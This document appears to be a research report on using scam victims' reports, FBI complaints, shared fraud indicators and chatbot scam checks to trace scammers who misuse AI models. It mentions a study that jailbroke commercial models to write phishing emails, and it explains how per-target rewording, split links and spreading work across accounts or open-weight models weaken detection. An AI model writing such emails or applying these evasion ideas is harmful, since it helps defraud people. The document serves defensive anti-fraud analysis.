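Since one report may be enough to expose a scam, the number of recipients matters as much as the reporting rate. If each of n recipients reports a message with probability r, independently of the others, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one report is therefore

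1 − (1 − r)^n.

Suppose each recipient independently has a 10% chance of reporting a phishing email, close to the 9.4% in the ETH Zurich experiment. The chance of at least one report is then 10% with one recipient and about 96% with 30 (1 − 0.9^30).

Lain and colleagues expect that if 100 employees of a company receive the same phishing email, someone will report it within five minutes "with high probability". In their experiment, however, only about 0.94% of recipients reported an email that quickly. By the same formula, the chance of at least one report in five minutes is 1 − 0.9906^100, or about 61%. Office staff reported more than twice as often, so the chance among them would be nearly 90% if their reports came equally quickly. A report within half an hour is a safer expectation, with a chance of at least 94% even at the average reporting rate.

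In practice, people's decisions to report are not independent. Everyone is less likely to report a convincing email. At the rate for the least-reported simulated email, the chance that at least one of 30 recipients reports it falls from 96% to about 83%. Some people may also not report an email because they assume a colleague already has.

### When AI writes a different message for each target

In a traditional mass mailing, everyone gets nearly the same text, so once one person reports it, a mail filter can look for the same wording and remove the other copies. Suppose instead that a scammer has a language model write a different email to each of 30 people, and that each person has a 10% chance of reporting theirs. The chance that at least one person reports an email is still 96%. But on average people report only three of the emails, and a filter that looks for their wording finds none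 of the other 27.

A shared link can restore most of what the defenders have lost. If all 30 emails lead to the same website, a single report is enough to block it for everyone, and the chance of getting that report is again 96%. The same applies if every email asks the reader to call the same phone number. A scammer can weaken this defence by dividing the recipients among several links or numbers:

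| Recipients who share a link or number | Chance that at least one reports it, if r = 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |

A scammer can use a model to reword an email for almost nothing, but has to buy each new domain or SIM card. Giving each recipient a different web address on the same domain is cheaper, but defenders can then block the whole domain. Blocking is harder when the scammer uses a free website builder or a link-shortening service such as Bitly, because many honest people use them too.

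Many scam texts contain no link. In *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, the most common scam opened with a friendly message apparently meant for somebody else. Job offers, like the one that reached OpenAI's investigator, made up another 5%. Of the texts classified as scams, 78% had no link. The true share may be lower, because the researchers counted texts with unflagged links separately. If all of those were scams too, the share without links would be about half.

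For texts without a link, the sender's phone number is often the best thing to block. The 213,659 different scam texts came from about 87,000 senders, which means many senders used more than one wording. Half of the phone numbers were still in service 48 days after sending a scam text. Agarwal and colleagues checked only whether each number was active, not whether it was still sending scams. Still, an operator that acted on the first report would often have had time to stop further messages.

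Operators will now have to act on such reports. Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers and protect consumers and businesses* (2026), published in July, require them to collect scam messages, links and phone numbers from their customers and to block the links and numbers. They must also limit how many messages a pay-as-you-go SIM card can send. The limit makes scams more expensive, but fewer people receive texts from each number, so each number is less likely to be reported. If 10% of recipients reported scam texts, a scammer who contacted only five people from each SIM card would lose fewer than half of the cards to reports.

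There is less evidence on how AI-written messages perform against real people. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, recruited 108 older volunteers through a seniors' community and a computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study of email behaviour, and each received one to three phishing emails. The researchers had obtained these emails from commercial AI models, in some cases with prompts designed to get around the models' safety training. One email offered a free coffee at a charity event. Anyone who clicked a link saw a page explaining the study.

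Twelve of the 108 volunteers (11%) clicked on one of the emails. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 18%. It might be higher outside a study, since the volunteers were expecting emails from researchers and may have been more careful than usual. But a click is only the first step towards losing money, and the study did not test whether people would have taken the next steps.

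The experiment had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the emails more persuasive. Of the 268 emails, 4.5% led to a click. In the ETH Zurich experiment, where people had written the emails, the rate was about 10% among employees who saw no warnings. The participants and emails were too different for a fair comparison, but these rates give no reason to think that AI-written phishing is unusually hard to resist.

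Heiding and Lermen also didn't test the effect of giving every target a different message. They used a set of templates, so several volunteers received essentially the same text, each with a different link. A mail filter could have matched these emails by their wording. The study didn't measure how many volunteers would have reported them, and the damage that individual wording does to crowd reporting has only been calculated, not measured.

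Individually worded emails may be less of an obstacle for an AI developer than for a mail filter. If one account generated all 30 emails, the developer has them all in its records, however much they differ. A single report with the exact text of one email could lead the developer to the account and then to the other 29, so the account connects the emails as a shared link would. The developer loses this advantage if the scammer spreads the work over many accounts or uses an open-weight model.

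As with phishing pages, the developer would need the wording more than the web address, because the model wrote the coffee offer with only a placeholder for the link. Takedown services need the address. Report Fraud's *How to report suspicious messages, calls and websites*, the police guidance for the public, warns that a forwarded email may bounce if its link is already known as spam, and says people need not resend it. This makes sense for removing websites, but if the email was a new version of a known scam, its wording never reaches anyone who could search for it.

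## FBI fraud complaints that mention AI

Unlike a forwarded scam email, a fraud complaint can show what happened after the scammer's message, including who paid, how much and to which account. Americans can file one with the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which the FBI set up in 2000. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, the first year for which the FBI counted how many mentioned AI.

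### How a complaint gets the "AI related" label

People file complaints on IC3's website. In a leaflet, the FBI advises them to give details of the payments and of any bank accounts, email addresses, websites and phone numbers the criminals used. It also tells them to keep the original emails and letters, which means the exact wording of a scam may stay with the victim.

In *Consumer Protection*, Bagdoyan (2026) told Congress on behalf of its audit office, the GAO, that complainants describe events in their own words and FBI analysts determine the type of crime and the loss from that account. The form has no list of scams to choose from. IC3 can respond by alerting a bank so that it freezes the money, combining related complaints into a referral for the police, or publishing a warning. The process the FBI describes has no step for sending complaints to an AI developer.

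Each complaint has only one crime type, such as investment fraud or extortion, but it can also have a "descriptor" for the tool or medium involved. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* introduced "AI related" as a descriptor, defined as "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The definition doesn't require the criminal to have used AI. It would cover hypothetical complaints from a victim who heard a cloned voice, one who lost money to a fake "AI trading robot" that contained no AI, and one who mentioned asking a chatbot for advice. It would leave out victims who didn't know the criminal had used AI.

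The definition also does not specify whether analysts apply the label by hand or search for certain words. The FBI did not use the label in earlier years, so readers can't tell from the 2025 figures whether AI-related fraud is growing.

### The totals, by crime and by age

The FBI counted 22,364 complaints as AI related, or 2.2% of the total. These complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or 4.3%. Their average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. Most of this difference comes from investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI and accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Without investment complaints, the average loss is about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

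| Group | Complaints mentioning AI | All complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 72,984 | 6.0% |
| Harassment or stalking | 763 | 21,557 | 3.5% |
| Employment | 691 | 24,688 | 2.8% |
| Romance and similar fraud | 626 | 23,159 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 89,129 | 2.0% |
| Tech support | 574 | 47,794 | 1.2% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 24,768 | 0.5% |
| Phishing | 803 | 191,561 | 0.4% |
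| Complainants aged 60 or older | 3,143 | 201,266 | 1.6% |
| Complainants aged 17 or younger | 355 | 13,168 | 2.7% |

The shares by crime type may be too low because the FBI's table of AI-related complaints by type adds up to 13,496, which leaves out 8,868 complaints. The report also gives two different numbers for complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency, 7,623 and 8,712. The missing complaints can't explain the gap between phishing and investment fraud. Even if all of them were about phishing, its share would rise only to 5.0%, below the 6.0% for investment fraud.

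### What the differences can show

The share of complaints that mention AI depends on how often criminals use it and how often victims notice, so the table doesn't show that investment scammers use AI 14 times as often as phishers. If we ignore mistaken mentions, a 6% share could mean that scammers used AI in 10% of cases and victims noticed it in 60% of those, or that scammers used it in 60% of cases and victims noticed it in 10% of those.

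Victims probably notice AI more in some frauds than in others. An investment scam can last for months and may include a fake video of a celebrity, while a phishing email may be a few lines long and doesn't look artificial if it is well written. The difference is even clearer in business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. The FBI warns that chatbots can quickly write official-sounding emails for this fraud, yet only one in 183 complaints about it mentions AI. An employee who believes that an email came from the boss has little reason to suspect that AI wrote it.

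The FBI reads too much into the investment figures. It argues that the gap between the $632 million in AI-related losses and the total of more than $8 billion demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Many victims probably don't realise this, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, because some of the other scams presumably involved no AI.

The age differences are just as hard to interpret. Extortion makes up 39% of complaints from people aged 17 or younger but under 5% of those from people 60 or older, so the two groups are largely reporting different crimes. Older people mention AI in a smaller share of their complaints, but the types of fraud they report don't seem to explain this. If they had mentioned AI at the average rate for each crime type, their overall share would have been about the same as everyone's. They may be less likely to suspect AI, or scammers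 may use it on them less. However, AI-related complaints make up slightly more of older people's losses (4.5%) than of all losses (4.3%).

Sometimes the person who files a complaint isn't the one who dealt with the scammer. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) found that someone else had filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over. A daughter who files a report for her father may never have heard the scammer's voice.

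Survey results suggest that victims report AI more often when asked about it directly. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults. Among those whose household had lost money to a scam in 2025, 12% said yes when asked whether it had involved AI or a deepfake (a realistic fake video, image or recording). That is more than five times the share of IC3 complaints that mention AI. The effect of asking could be smaller than this gap suggests, because the two groups had experienced different mixes of crime and a direct question may encourage guesses. Gallup also warns that victims may find AI difficult to detect.

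### How much fraud goes unreported

These percentages describe only people who complained, and most victims of fraud don't complain to the government. The FTC has tried to estimate what is missing from its database, which combines reports from the public with data from other organisations, including some from IC3. It took its reporting rates from a study that compared the customers named in nine FTC cases with the complaints on file. On average, 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the typical loss was below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher.

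The FTC then divided the reported losses for 2024 by these rates:

$154 million ÷ 0.020 + $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 ≈ $196 billion

This assumes that someone who loses $200,000 is no more likely to complain than someone who loses $2,000. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, but losses of that size made up 93% of the money reported. The FTC therefore made a second estimate, assuming that everyone who loses at least $10,000 complains. That lowers the total to $31.3 billion, a sixth of the first estimate. The whole difference comes from the complaint rate for losses of at least $10,000, which is unknown.

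Neither assumption is likely to be right. Gallup found that victims of scams costing $2,000 or more reported 20% of them to the FTC or federal police. Applying that rate to the largest losses reported to the FTC would give a total of nearly $80 billion. Gallup's own estimate for 2025, based on what victims said they had lost, is $68 billion. Both figures are rough, but they suggest the often-quoted $196 billion is too high.

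Scaling up the FBI's AI figure in the same way is harder to justify. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates that the true cost of all online crime is about seven times the losses reported to the FBI. Its estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the reported figure. This multiplier can account for victims who never complained, but not for those who complained without noticing the AI. The federation also describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to its total, although the FBI's overall loss figure already includes AI-related losses.

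Surveys in other countries also find that many victims do not report scams, but their figures are easy to misread. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a nonprofit, surveyed 17,460 adults in 13 Asian markets in 2026. According to a summary published with GASA's *Measuring What Matters*, 9% had lost money in the past year, either directly or through stolen personal information, and 4% had reported a scam to the authorities. This 4% appears to be a share of all adults surveyed, not of victims. If everyone who reported a scam had lost money, about 44% of victims would have reported. The true share could be lower, because some people may have reported scams without losing money.

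GASA's European survey supports this reading. The German broadcaster DW gives its reporting rate as 39%, apparently among people who had suffered a loss.

A rate of around 40% is still much higher than the 2.0% to 6.7% in the FTC's case records. GASA's question covered any authority, including local police, and people may remember making a report that they only meant to make. American surveys about reporting to federal agencies found lower rates. Gallup found that 13% of scams were reported to the FTC or federal police, and AARP, an organisation for older Americans, found 14%. The rate for IC3 alone must be lower still.

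### Who complains less, and why

Victims are less likely to report small losses. In Gallup's survey, they reported to federal authorities only 3% of scams that cost them less than $125, compared with 11% of those that cost between $125 and $1,999. IC3's complaints therefore overrepresent expensive frauds. If scammers mostly use AI to run many scams that each take a small amount, most victims will be missing from IC3's data.

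Age also affects reporting, though the evidence is less clear. Bagdoyan cites a Justice Department study in which people over and under 60 experienced fraud at the same rate, and says that older people are less likely to report it. Older people file more fraud reports with the FTC than younger people for their share of the population, but about three-quarters of those reports concern scams in which they lost no money. They report actual losses less often than younger people do. Gallup also found similar rates of victimisation at all ages, so older victims probably do complain less.

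Shame keeps some victims from reporting. People Gallup interviewed often blamed themselves, however much they had lost. The FBI thinks that shame, fear and confusion often stop young people from reporting sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of them. IC3 still received more than 75,000 sextortion reports in 2025. AI-made images may matter in sextortion, but the FBI doesn't publish how many of these reports mention AI.

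Many victims also doubt that reporting will help. Of those in Gallup's survey who had told no organisation, 75% didn't expect reporting to get their money back, 64% didn't think it would stop future scams, and 58% were unsure where to report. These percentages come from a small group, because 79% of victims had told at least one organisation, most often their bank. This preference for banks is consistent with a poll described in Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026), in which 55% of adults were very or extremely confident that they could report a scam to a bank or card company, but only about a quarter felt the same about the police.

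Their doubts often prove correct. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme FRONTLINE, describes a widower who lost $800,000 to a woman he had met online. He tried to report it to his local police and the FBI, but he says nothing came of it. The reporters later used leaked documents and cryptocurrency wallet addresses to trace the fake woman and the money to a scam compound in Myanmar. They also found hundreds of pages of his conversations with her.

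### From 100,000 victims to 88 reports

A hypothetical example shows how quickly these losses add up. Suppose scammers use AI to defraud 100,000 people in a year, 4% of them complain to IC3, and 2.2% of those complaints mention AI. The number left is

100,000 × 0.04 × 0.022 = 88.

The 4% is a guess within the range of the FTC's case records. The 2.2% is the share for all IC3 complaints, and people whom scammers had really deceived with AI would probably mention it more often. Replacing these numbers with Gallup's gives a more hopeful result:

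| | 2.2% mention AI | 12% mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of victims complain | 88 reports | 480 reports |
| 13% of victims complain | 286 reports | 1,560 reports |

Whether 88 reports are enough depends on how many scams they cover. They would probably be plenty if one group had defrauded all 100,000 people. But if 10,000 small groups had each defrauded ten people, at least 99% of the groups would have no complaint mentioning AI.

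Selecting complaints by this label also excludes some that could be useful. In the first version of the example, 3,912 of the 4,000 complaints don't mention AI, although AI was involved in every one. Some of these may contain a message or an email address that a developer could match with its own records. If the FBI shares complaints with AI developers, it should not select them by this label alone. Choosing those that quote the scammer's words would probably produce more matches.

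### What new questions could add

The simplest addition to IC3's form would be a question about whether the complainant saw or heard anything that suggested AI, with "don't know" as a possible answer. A complaint that doesn't mention AI could come from someone who looked for signs of it and found none, or from someone who never thought about it. A direct question would distinguish these cases. It would also sharply increase the number of AI-related complaints, and the FBI would have to avoid presenting that as a sharp increase in crime.

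A follow-up question could cover what the person noticed. "The voice was my grandson's, but he was at school" is much better evidence than "it must have been AI". The answer would also help analysts distinguish complaints about criminals using AI from complaints about fake AI investments.

The FBI's complaint form would help AI developers most if it asked for the exact words of the first few messages and any recordings or images in their original form. Victims can often supply these without knowing anything about AI. The form could also ask whether the FBI may share the material with technology companies.

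Fraud victims can't identify the model a scammer used unless the scammer left an obvious trace of it. Forms for reporting flaws in AI systems can include a field for the product's name, because the person reporting has usually used the product. A fraud victim sees only the result, and can't tell whether the scammer used a model to choose targets or plan the next reply. Asking "Which AI tool did the criminal use?" would mostly collect guesses, probably the names of the best-known products.

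Adding questions to the IC3 form may also reduce the number of complaints. The FTC cites a study of its own reporting website in which two economists found that a simpler design substantially increased reports, with the largest increase among older people. If a longer IC3 form deterred a tenth of complainants, the number of usable reports would still rise as long as the share containing usable evidence grew by more than a ninth (0.9 × 10/9 = 1). But the people who gave up would lose their chance of having a bank freeze their money. It would be safer to make the new questions optional and ask them only after people submit the complaint.

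## Scam leads shared between companies: WhatsApp, OpenAI and the Global Signal Exchange

The FBI's process for fraud complaints has no step for informing AI developers, but technology companies do share leads with one another. A messaging service that spots a group of scammers can alert the company whose model they use. For example, WhatsApp gave OpenAI a lead about a group of scammers in Cambodia.

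### The Poipet network

On 31 July 2026 OpenAI described the scam network, which it had removed from ChatGPT earlier that year. Its investigation found a group of accounts very likely based in Cambodia, probably in or around Poipet, a city that news reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds and human trafficking.

The network ran several kinds of scam at once. Some users posed as romantic partners and later introduced their targets to fake investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others claimed to represent a gambling site paying out a bonus or a police force collecting a fine. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, and to make images of passports, legal notices and trading screens. Once a victim had paid, the scammers asked for a screenshot of the transfer as proof.

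The ChatGPT records also showed parts of the operation that its targets could hardly have reported. Some users kept lists of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, or advertised "chatter" jobs in Poipet with free flights and meals. A few conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish what happened to any individual, but some people sending the messages may have been victims themselves.

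OpenAI banned the accounts, took steps to keep the users from returning, and passed indicators to other companies and the authorities. Based on the scammers' own messages, it estimates that they may have interacted with hundreds of targets. Some targets apparently lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify this.

OpenAI does not disclose whether a victim had reported the scammers or what WhatsApp supplied, which could have been phone numbers, group names or the text of messages. WhatsApp can read chats mainly through user reports, so a lead containing the scammers' messages would probably have come from one, but a lead based on phone numbers or unusual account activity might not have. OpenAI also doesn't say how many accounts were involved. It gives no dates for the lead, the ban or the accounts' first use, so nobody outside the companies can calculate how long after the first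 scam message, or after the lead, the ban came.

Companies also share leads in the other direction. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it and Meta had each shared information that helped with further investigations. When WhatsApp banned fake investment groups run by another set of Cambodian scammers, OpenAI could also see the scammers begin generating messages that told their targets a competitor had falsely reported the groups.

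### What starts a developer's investigation

The Poipet case is unusual because OpenAI states where the lead came from. In two other scams, the targets included OpenAI's own staff. The Wrong Number group texted an investigator's British phone, and a different Cambodian group later texted an investigator while targeting American numbers. The American texts invited people to join WhatsApp groups where, according to OpenAI, a newcomer would see half a dozen accounts discussing investments, one posing as an expert and the rest as investors with varying experience. The scammers had translated the entire discussion from Chinese in a single block.

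OpenAI doesn't explain whether either text started an investigation. The investigators may have received them after the company had already found the accounts.

OpenAI's hacking cases overlap with published research by security companies. Some Chinese-speaking users resembled phishing groups that Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking. In that case, an email address connected a ChatGPT account to phishing messages. Activity by some Korean-speaking users overlapped with a Trellix report on phishing against diplomatic missions in South Korea. Security companies often get their evidence from organisations under attack, so the targets may have contributed indirectly. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the research led it to the accounts or helped it identify their users later.

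Google has more ways to see both an attacker's use of AI and the attack itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that used Google's Gemini model to look for particular people's email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the same group target all those accounts with phishing. Most of the other cases involve government-backed groups that Google tracks under established names, and some of their requests triggered Gemini's safety systems. Google discovered another use of Gemini through samples of HONESTCUE, a malicious program that prompts the model to write part of the program's code.

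Anthropic's search-engine spam case needed no outside report at all, because the company found the network by grouping its own users' conversations.

| Case | What the developer discloses about its start | Known role of victims or targets |
|---|---|---|
| Poipet scams, OpenAI | A lead from WhatsApp | None disclosed |
| Job and investment texts, OpenAI | Not stated | The scammers texted OpenAI investigators |
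| Chinese- and Korean-speaking hackers, OpenAI | Not stated, but overlaps with security companies' research | None disclosed |
| Phishing research with Gemini, Google | Not stated, but Google observed the attacks that followed | None disclosed |
| HONESTCUE, Google | Malware samples | None disclosed |
| Search-engine spam, Anthropic | Patterns across conversations | None |

No developer credits an ordinary victim's report with starting any of these cases. This is weak evidence that such reports are useless, because developers often don't explain how a case began, and a partner's lead may have started with a victim. The published cases are also a selection. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds between February 2024 and October 2025, and a developer has reasons to choose cases that make good examples.

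### How the Global Signal Exchange works

WhatsApp could alert OpenAI because the two companies had worked together before. A bank or consumer group that hears from victims may not know anyone at an AI developer. Separate agreements between every pair of 100 organisations would require 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 agreements, while joining a central exchange would require 100, one each.

The Global Signal Exchange (GSE) is a British nonprofit that provides such a service for fraud and other online abuse. Google announced it in October 2024 with GASA and the DNS Research Federation, which studies internet domains. *The new Global Signal Exchange will help fight scams and fraud* (Storey and Zebarjadi, 2024) reports that in the pilot, Google contributed more than 100,000 web addresses of dishonest merchants on its shopping service and took in a million entries from the exchange. The research company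 Oxford Information Labs (OXIL) now owns the GSE.

The exchange calls its entries "signals", but they are mostly indicators. It began with web and internet addresses and later added others, including phone numbers and email accounts. An organisation needs accreditation to join. *Let's Stop Chasing Ghosts* (Kaganovich, Naumann and colleagues, 2026) explains that a new member signs one agreement and can then connect several of its departments. A member can send an indicator to one other member, a chosen group or everyone, and can receive indicators that others have shared.

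When a customer reports a fake investment website to a bank that belongs to the exchange, the bank can submit the site's address. An advertising company can then check whether it is running ads for the site, a web host can look for related websites, and a browser maker can consider warning users. Each member decides for itself what to do. Analysts can ask questions about the exchange's domain data in plain language through a chat tool called Compass.

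Google, Microsoft and Meta, which all develop AI models, belong to the exchange. Kaganovich and colleagues describe Google using it to investigate fraudulent accounts, take down scams and train scam detectors, but they don't mention searching for scammers among Gemini's users. OpenAI has joined GASA, which supports the exchange, but that doesn't make it a member of the exchange. GASA's *OpenAI Joins the Global Anti-Scam Alliance as Foundation Member* mentions research, an advisory board and cooperation between industries, but not the exchange.

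The exchange grew from about 40 million indicators at its launch to 380 million in September 2025. GovTech Singapore's *First government agency to join the GSE* (2025) lists more than 30 members at that time. By February 2026 the exchange had over a billion indicators from more than 50 data feeds and 100 organisations. Cifas (2026), a British fraud prevention body with nearly 800 member organisations, put the total at more than 1.3 billion in July 2026.

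This total is a poor measure of how many victims have reported something. GASA's *WhoisXML API Joins Global Signal Exchange* describes one member that supplies a daily list of newly registered domains it considers likely to be used for phishing. Those domains may enter the exchange before anyone has received a message about them. Cifas, whose members contribute scam indicators to a shared store, added almost 500 on its first day. The whole exchange grew by about 820 million between early September 2025 and late June 2026, or roughly 2.8 million a day. Indicators that started with a person's report could easily be a tiny fraction of the total.

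### What the exchange has achieved

The best published result came from only 91 indicators. New Business' *How 87 email addresses became 50,000 disruptions* (2026), a text promoting the exchange, reports that Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) shared 87 email addresses and four web addresses. Google found a group of Gmail accounts linked to organised criminals in West Africa, who were running invoice fraud, extortion and other scams. The investigation led to action against nearly 50,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 550 per indicator, and more than 5,000 fake websites. Google also sent the NCA a criminal referral.

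This result strongly supports sharing information with Google, but it is weaker evidence for the exchange itself, because Google made the connections and the NCA could presumably have sent it the same short list directly. The addresses came from a police agency and may have been much more reliable than a typical entry. It is also unclear from the case study whether the NCA got them from victims.

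The list of 50,000 accounts may be the most useful result of the case for AI developers. A scammer who had used one of those email addresses to register with ChatGPT or Claude would be easy to find. Google could have checked whether any of the accounts had used Gemini, but neither New Business nor Kaganovich and colleagues mention such a check.

Most of the exchange's other published figures measure activity, not results. In June 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, the exchange introduced a tool that lets members automatically report whether an indicator they received concerned fraud. Contributors can also see how well their own indicators perform. With enough feedback, the exchange could calculate each source's accuracy and stop treating a billion entries as equally good.

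Other exchanges have the same difficulty. Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* covers 12 private services in the United States, using interviews and surveys of their operators. It found no standard way to measure whether sharing reduces fraud. People in the industry also told Aspen that some companies pay to join an exchange and then neither contribute data nor answer requests, but Aspen could not establish how common this is. Many companies worry about the law. One reason, PPC Land notes, is that it may be unclear who is liable if a shared indicator leads to the removal of an honest business's website.

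Meta runs a smaller alternative, the Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange (FIRE), through which it has exchanged fraud indicators with banks, retailers and telephone companies since 2024. The GSE lets any member share with any other, whereas FIRE connects each partner with Meta. An arrangement like FIRE could suit an AI developer, which would control the format and could ask its partners for the exact evidence it needs. In May 2026 Meta announced that it was using FIRE and information from Visa against fake gambling sites with World Cup branding. Companies can also work directly with the police, as Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026) describes.

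### Reporting a scam through Scam.org

GASA launched Scam.org in March 2026 as a single place where people anywhere could check a suspicious message, report a scam and get help. It works in more than 50 languages and uses OpenAI's models. Suppose a woman in São Paulo receives a job offer with a link and pastes the message into the site. The site's assistant assesses it using data from security companies such as Netcraft and Spamhaus. If it looks like a scam, the assistant can direct her to a Brazilian reporting channel and a support organisation.

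At launch, she could not have filed a report through the site itself. GASA's *Global Anti-Scam Alliance Launches Scam.org with OpenAI and Key Partners* (2026) said reporting would be added "in the coming months", with plans to send the reports to the Global Signal Exchange. By early December, GASA had announced that Scam.org had joined the exchange, "connecting public scam reports and website checks with global intelligence".

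The announcement suggests that reporting now works, but GASA's short description of it doesn't include the number of reports or an example of a scam that a report helped to stop. It's also unclear from the description whether the site adds the website addresses people check to the exchange or only looks them up there.

OpenAI's published role is to supply the models. Under GASA's plan, reports go to the exchange, and the plan doesn't mention OpenAI's investigators. If OpenAI isn't a member of the exchange, it has no obvious way to receive the São Paulo report. Its systems presumably process the woman's message so that the assistant can answer her, but that doesn't mean anybody at OpenAI treats it as evidence against a ChatGPT user. Scam.org's agreement with OpenAI might forbid using it that way.

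Joining the exchange might not help OpenAI much with this report, because the exchange could store the link from the job offer but probably not the offer's wording.

### Scam checks in chatbots

AI developers already receive the wording of many suspicious messages when people ask chatbots whether the messages are scams. In OpenAI's recorded talk *Scams in the Age of AI* (2025), the investigator Jack Stubbs describes ChatGPT users pasting in texts and emails, uploading screenshots or asking about a strange phone call.

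OpenAI's estimate that such checks are up to three times as common as scammers' use comes from an internal analysis, which Stubbs said took place over the previous couple of weeks. It compared the number of interactions in which people checked for scams with the number involving scammers. OpenAI hasn't published the two totals or the method, so it's unclear how it recognised either group. Presumably it could count only the scammers it knew about. A scammer's translation requests are easy to miss, and if OpenAI missed many scammers, the true ratio is lower.

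Stubbs also described the ratio as three people protecting themselves for every attempt by a scammer. The analysis doesn't support this description because it counted interactions, not people. A worried person may ask several questions about the same text, and a scammer may translate hundreds of messages a day.

The estimate also implies a lot of misuse. OpenAI reports "millions" of scam checks a month, which means at least two million. If people use ChatGPT to check for scams at most three times as often as scammers use it, then scammers have at least 670,000 interactions with it a month. This assumes that OpenAI defined a scam check the same way in both statements.

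Stubbs also said that in every scam operation OpenAI had disrupted in the preceding few months, it had seen other people asking ChatGPT about the same scam. This observation matters more for connecting victims' evidence with AI accounts. OpenAI therefore had evidence from both the scammers and their targets in its own records, and was able to connect the two. However, it seems to have done so after an investigation was under way, and it doesn't report that a user's question about a scam has ever started one.

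A developer could also try working in the other direction, starting with the scam checks. It could group those that contain similar messages, as Anthropic's Clio does with conversations in general, and look for groups that are growing quickly. It could then search its records for accounts that had produced the same text. In the Wrong Number case, the scammers had generated their cold-call messages with ChatGPT, so a copy that a target pasted into ChatGPT might have matched one word for word. If the developer found no match, its model may not have written the message, but the developer could still warn other companies about the scam.

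Scam checks have advantages over official complaints. People usually make them before losing money, so the checks could shorten the delay between a scam's start and its discovery. They may include the exact message, which complaint forms often don't collect. They could also reach people who would never file a report. GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2026), a survey of 58,900 adults in 42 markets, found that 75% had encountered a scam in the past year but only 3% had reported one to the authorities.

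The accuracy of scam checks is unknown. People ask ChatGPT about messages they're unsure of, and some of those messages may be genuine, such as a reminder from their bank. Most of these false leads would be harmless, since no scammer's account would contain the bank's text. But if a small business used ChatGPT to write a pushy advertisement and several recipients asked whether it was a scam, the search would lead to the business's account. Before taking any action, a developer would have to examine what the account had been doing.

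Coverage is also uncertain. Stubbs cited a survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would use a free AI tool to spot scams, but only 31% of those people had thought of using one such as ChatGPT. Someone who already trusts a scammer has even less reason to ask, so scam checks are most promising for mass texts, which reach many people who will be suspicious, and least promising for a romance scam with a few devoted targets.

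At the end of a scam check, a chatbot could ask whether the user wants to report the message. The user would then know what they were agreeing to, and the developer would have a smaller and probably more accurate set of messages to search.

### Can shared indicators lead to an AI account?

The main objection to sending AI developers a list of fraud indicators is that most indicators don't identify an AI account. A web address leads to a web host, and a phone number leads to a mobile operator. An email address can lead to a ChatGPT account only if the scammer registered with it, which a careful scammer can easily avoid.

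Scammers may not have their own account with the developer. *How global scammers use U.S. tech to fleece people* (2026), another report by the Associated Press and FRONTLINE, describes a man who was trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as a Singaporean woman and targeted about 50,000 people in a month, using software built with American companies' AI models. In such cases, the developer's customer may be the company that made the software, so the scammer's email address may not be in the developer's list of users. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a similar arrangement behind Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have its own model but relied on commercial ones.

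The objection is weaker for indicators that appear in scammers' conversations with ChatGPT. Stubbs told Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data* that basic translation is scammers' most common misuse of OpenAI's models. When a scammer asks ChatGPT to translate a message to a victim, OpenAI receives any wallet address, bank account number, Telegram name or fake employer's name it contains. These may be better search terms than the address of a phishing page.

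A match could still point to the wrong person, because people targeted by scammers paste the same details into chatbots to check for scams. Suppose a reported phone number appears in 40 ChatGPT conversations. If OpenAI's highest estimate held for this phone number, 30 conversations would come from people checking the scam and ten from scammers. Automatically banning every account that mentioned the number would mostly punish people who were trying to protect themselves.

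Existing exchanges also tend to share the wrong kind of evidence for detecting AI misuse. Aspen compared them by seven types of data: domains and internet addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, financial account numbers, transaction details, cryptocurrency addresses and identity checks. The list doesn't include message text, voice recordings or images, which are what AI models produce. Tracing this content to an account takes other methods, all of which require a copy of it.

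The case for central sharing is much stronger when AI developers supply the information. A fake investment site's address may be useless for finding a ChatGPT account, but if OpenAI finds the address in a scammer's conversation and shares it, a browser can block the site. A bank can likewise block payments to an account that the scammers mention. OpenAI shared indicators after the Poipet bans, though it doesn't say whether anyone used them to stop a scam. Such sharing could matter a great deal when scammers keep operating after a ban, as those behind the scooter scheme LSSC may have done.

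Direct arrangements with messaging services, banks and reporting channels look like a more promising source of leads for AI developers than access to a billion indicators. A messaging service could send the text its users reported, the date and the sender's number. A bank could add the name of the fake company and the account that received the money. Each developer would still see only part of the problem, because scammers switch between models. A group of developers could therefore agree on a common format and receive the same leads.

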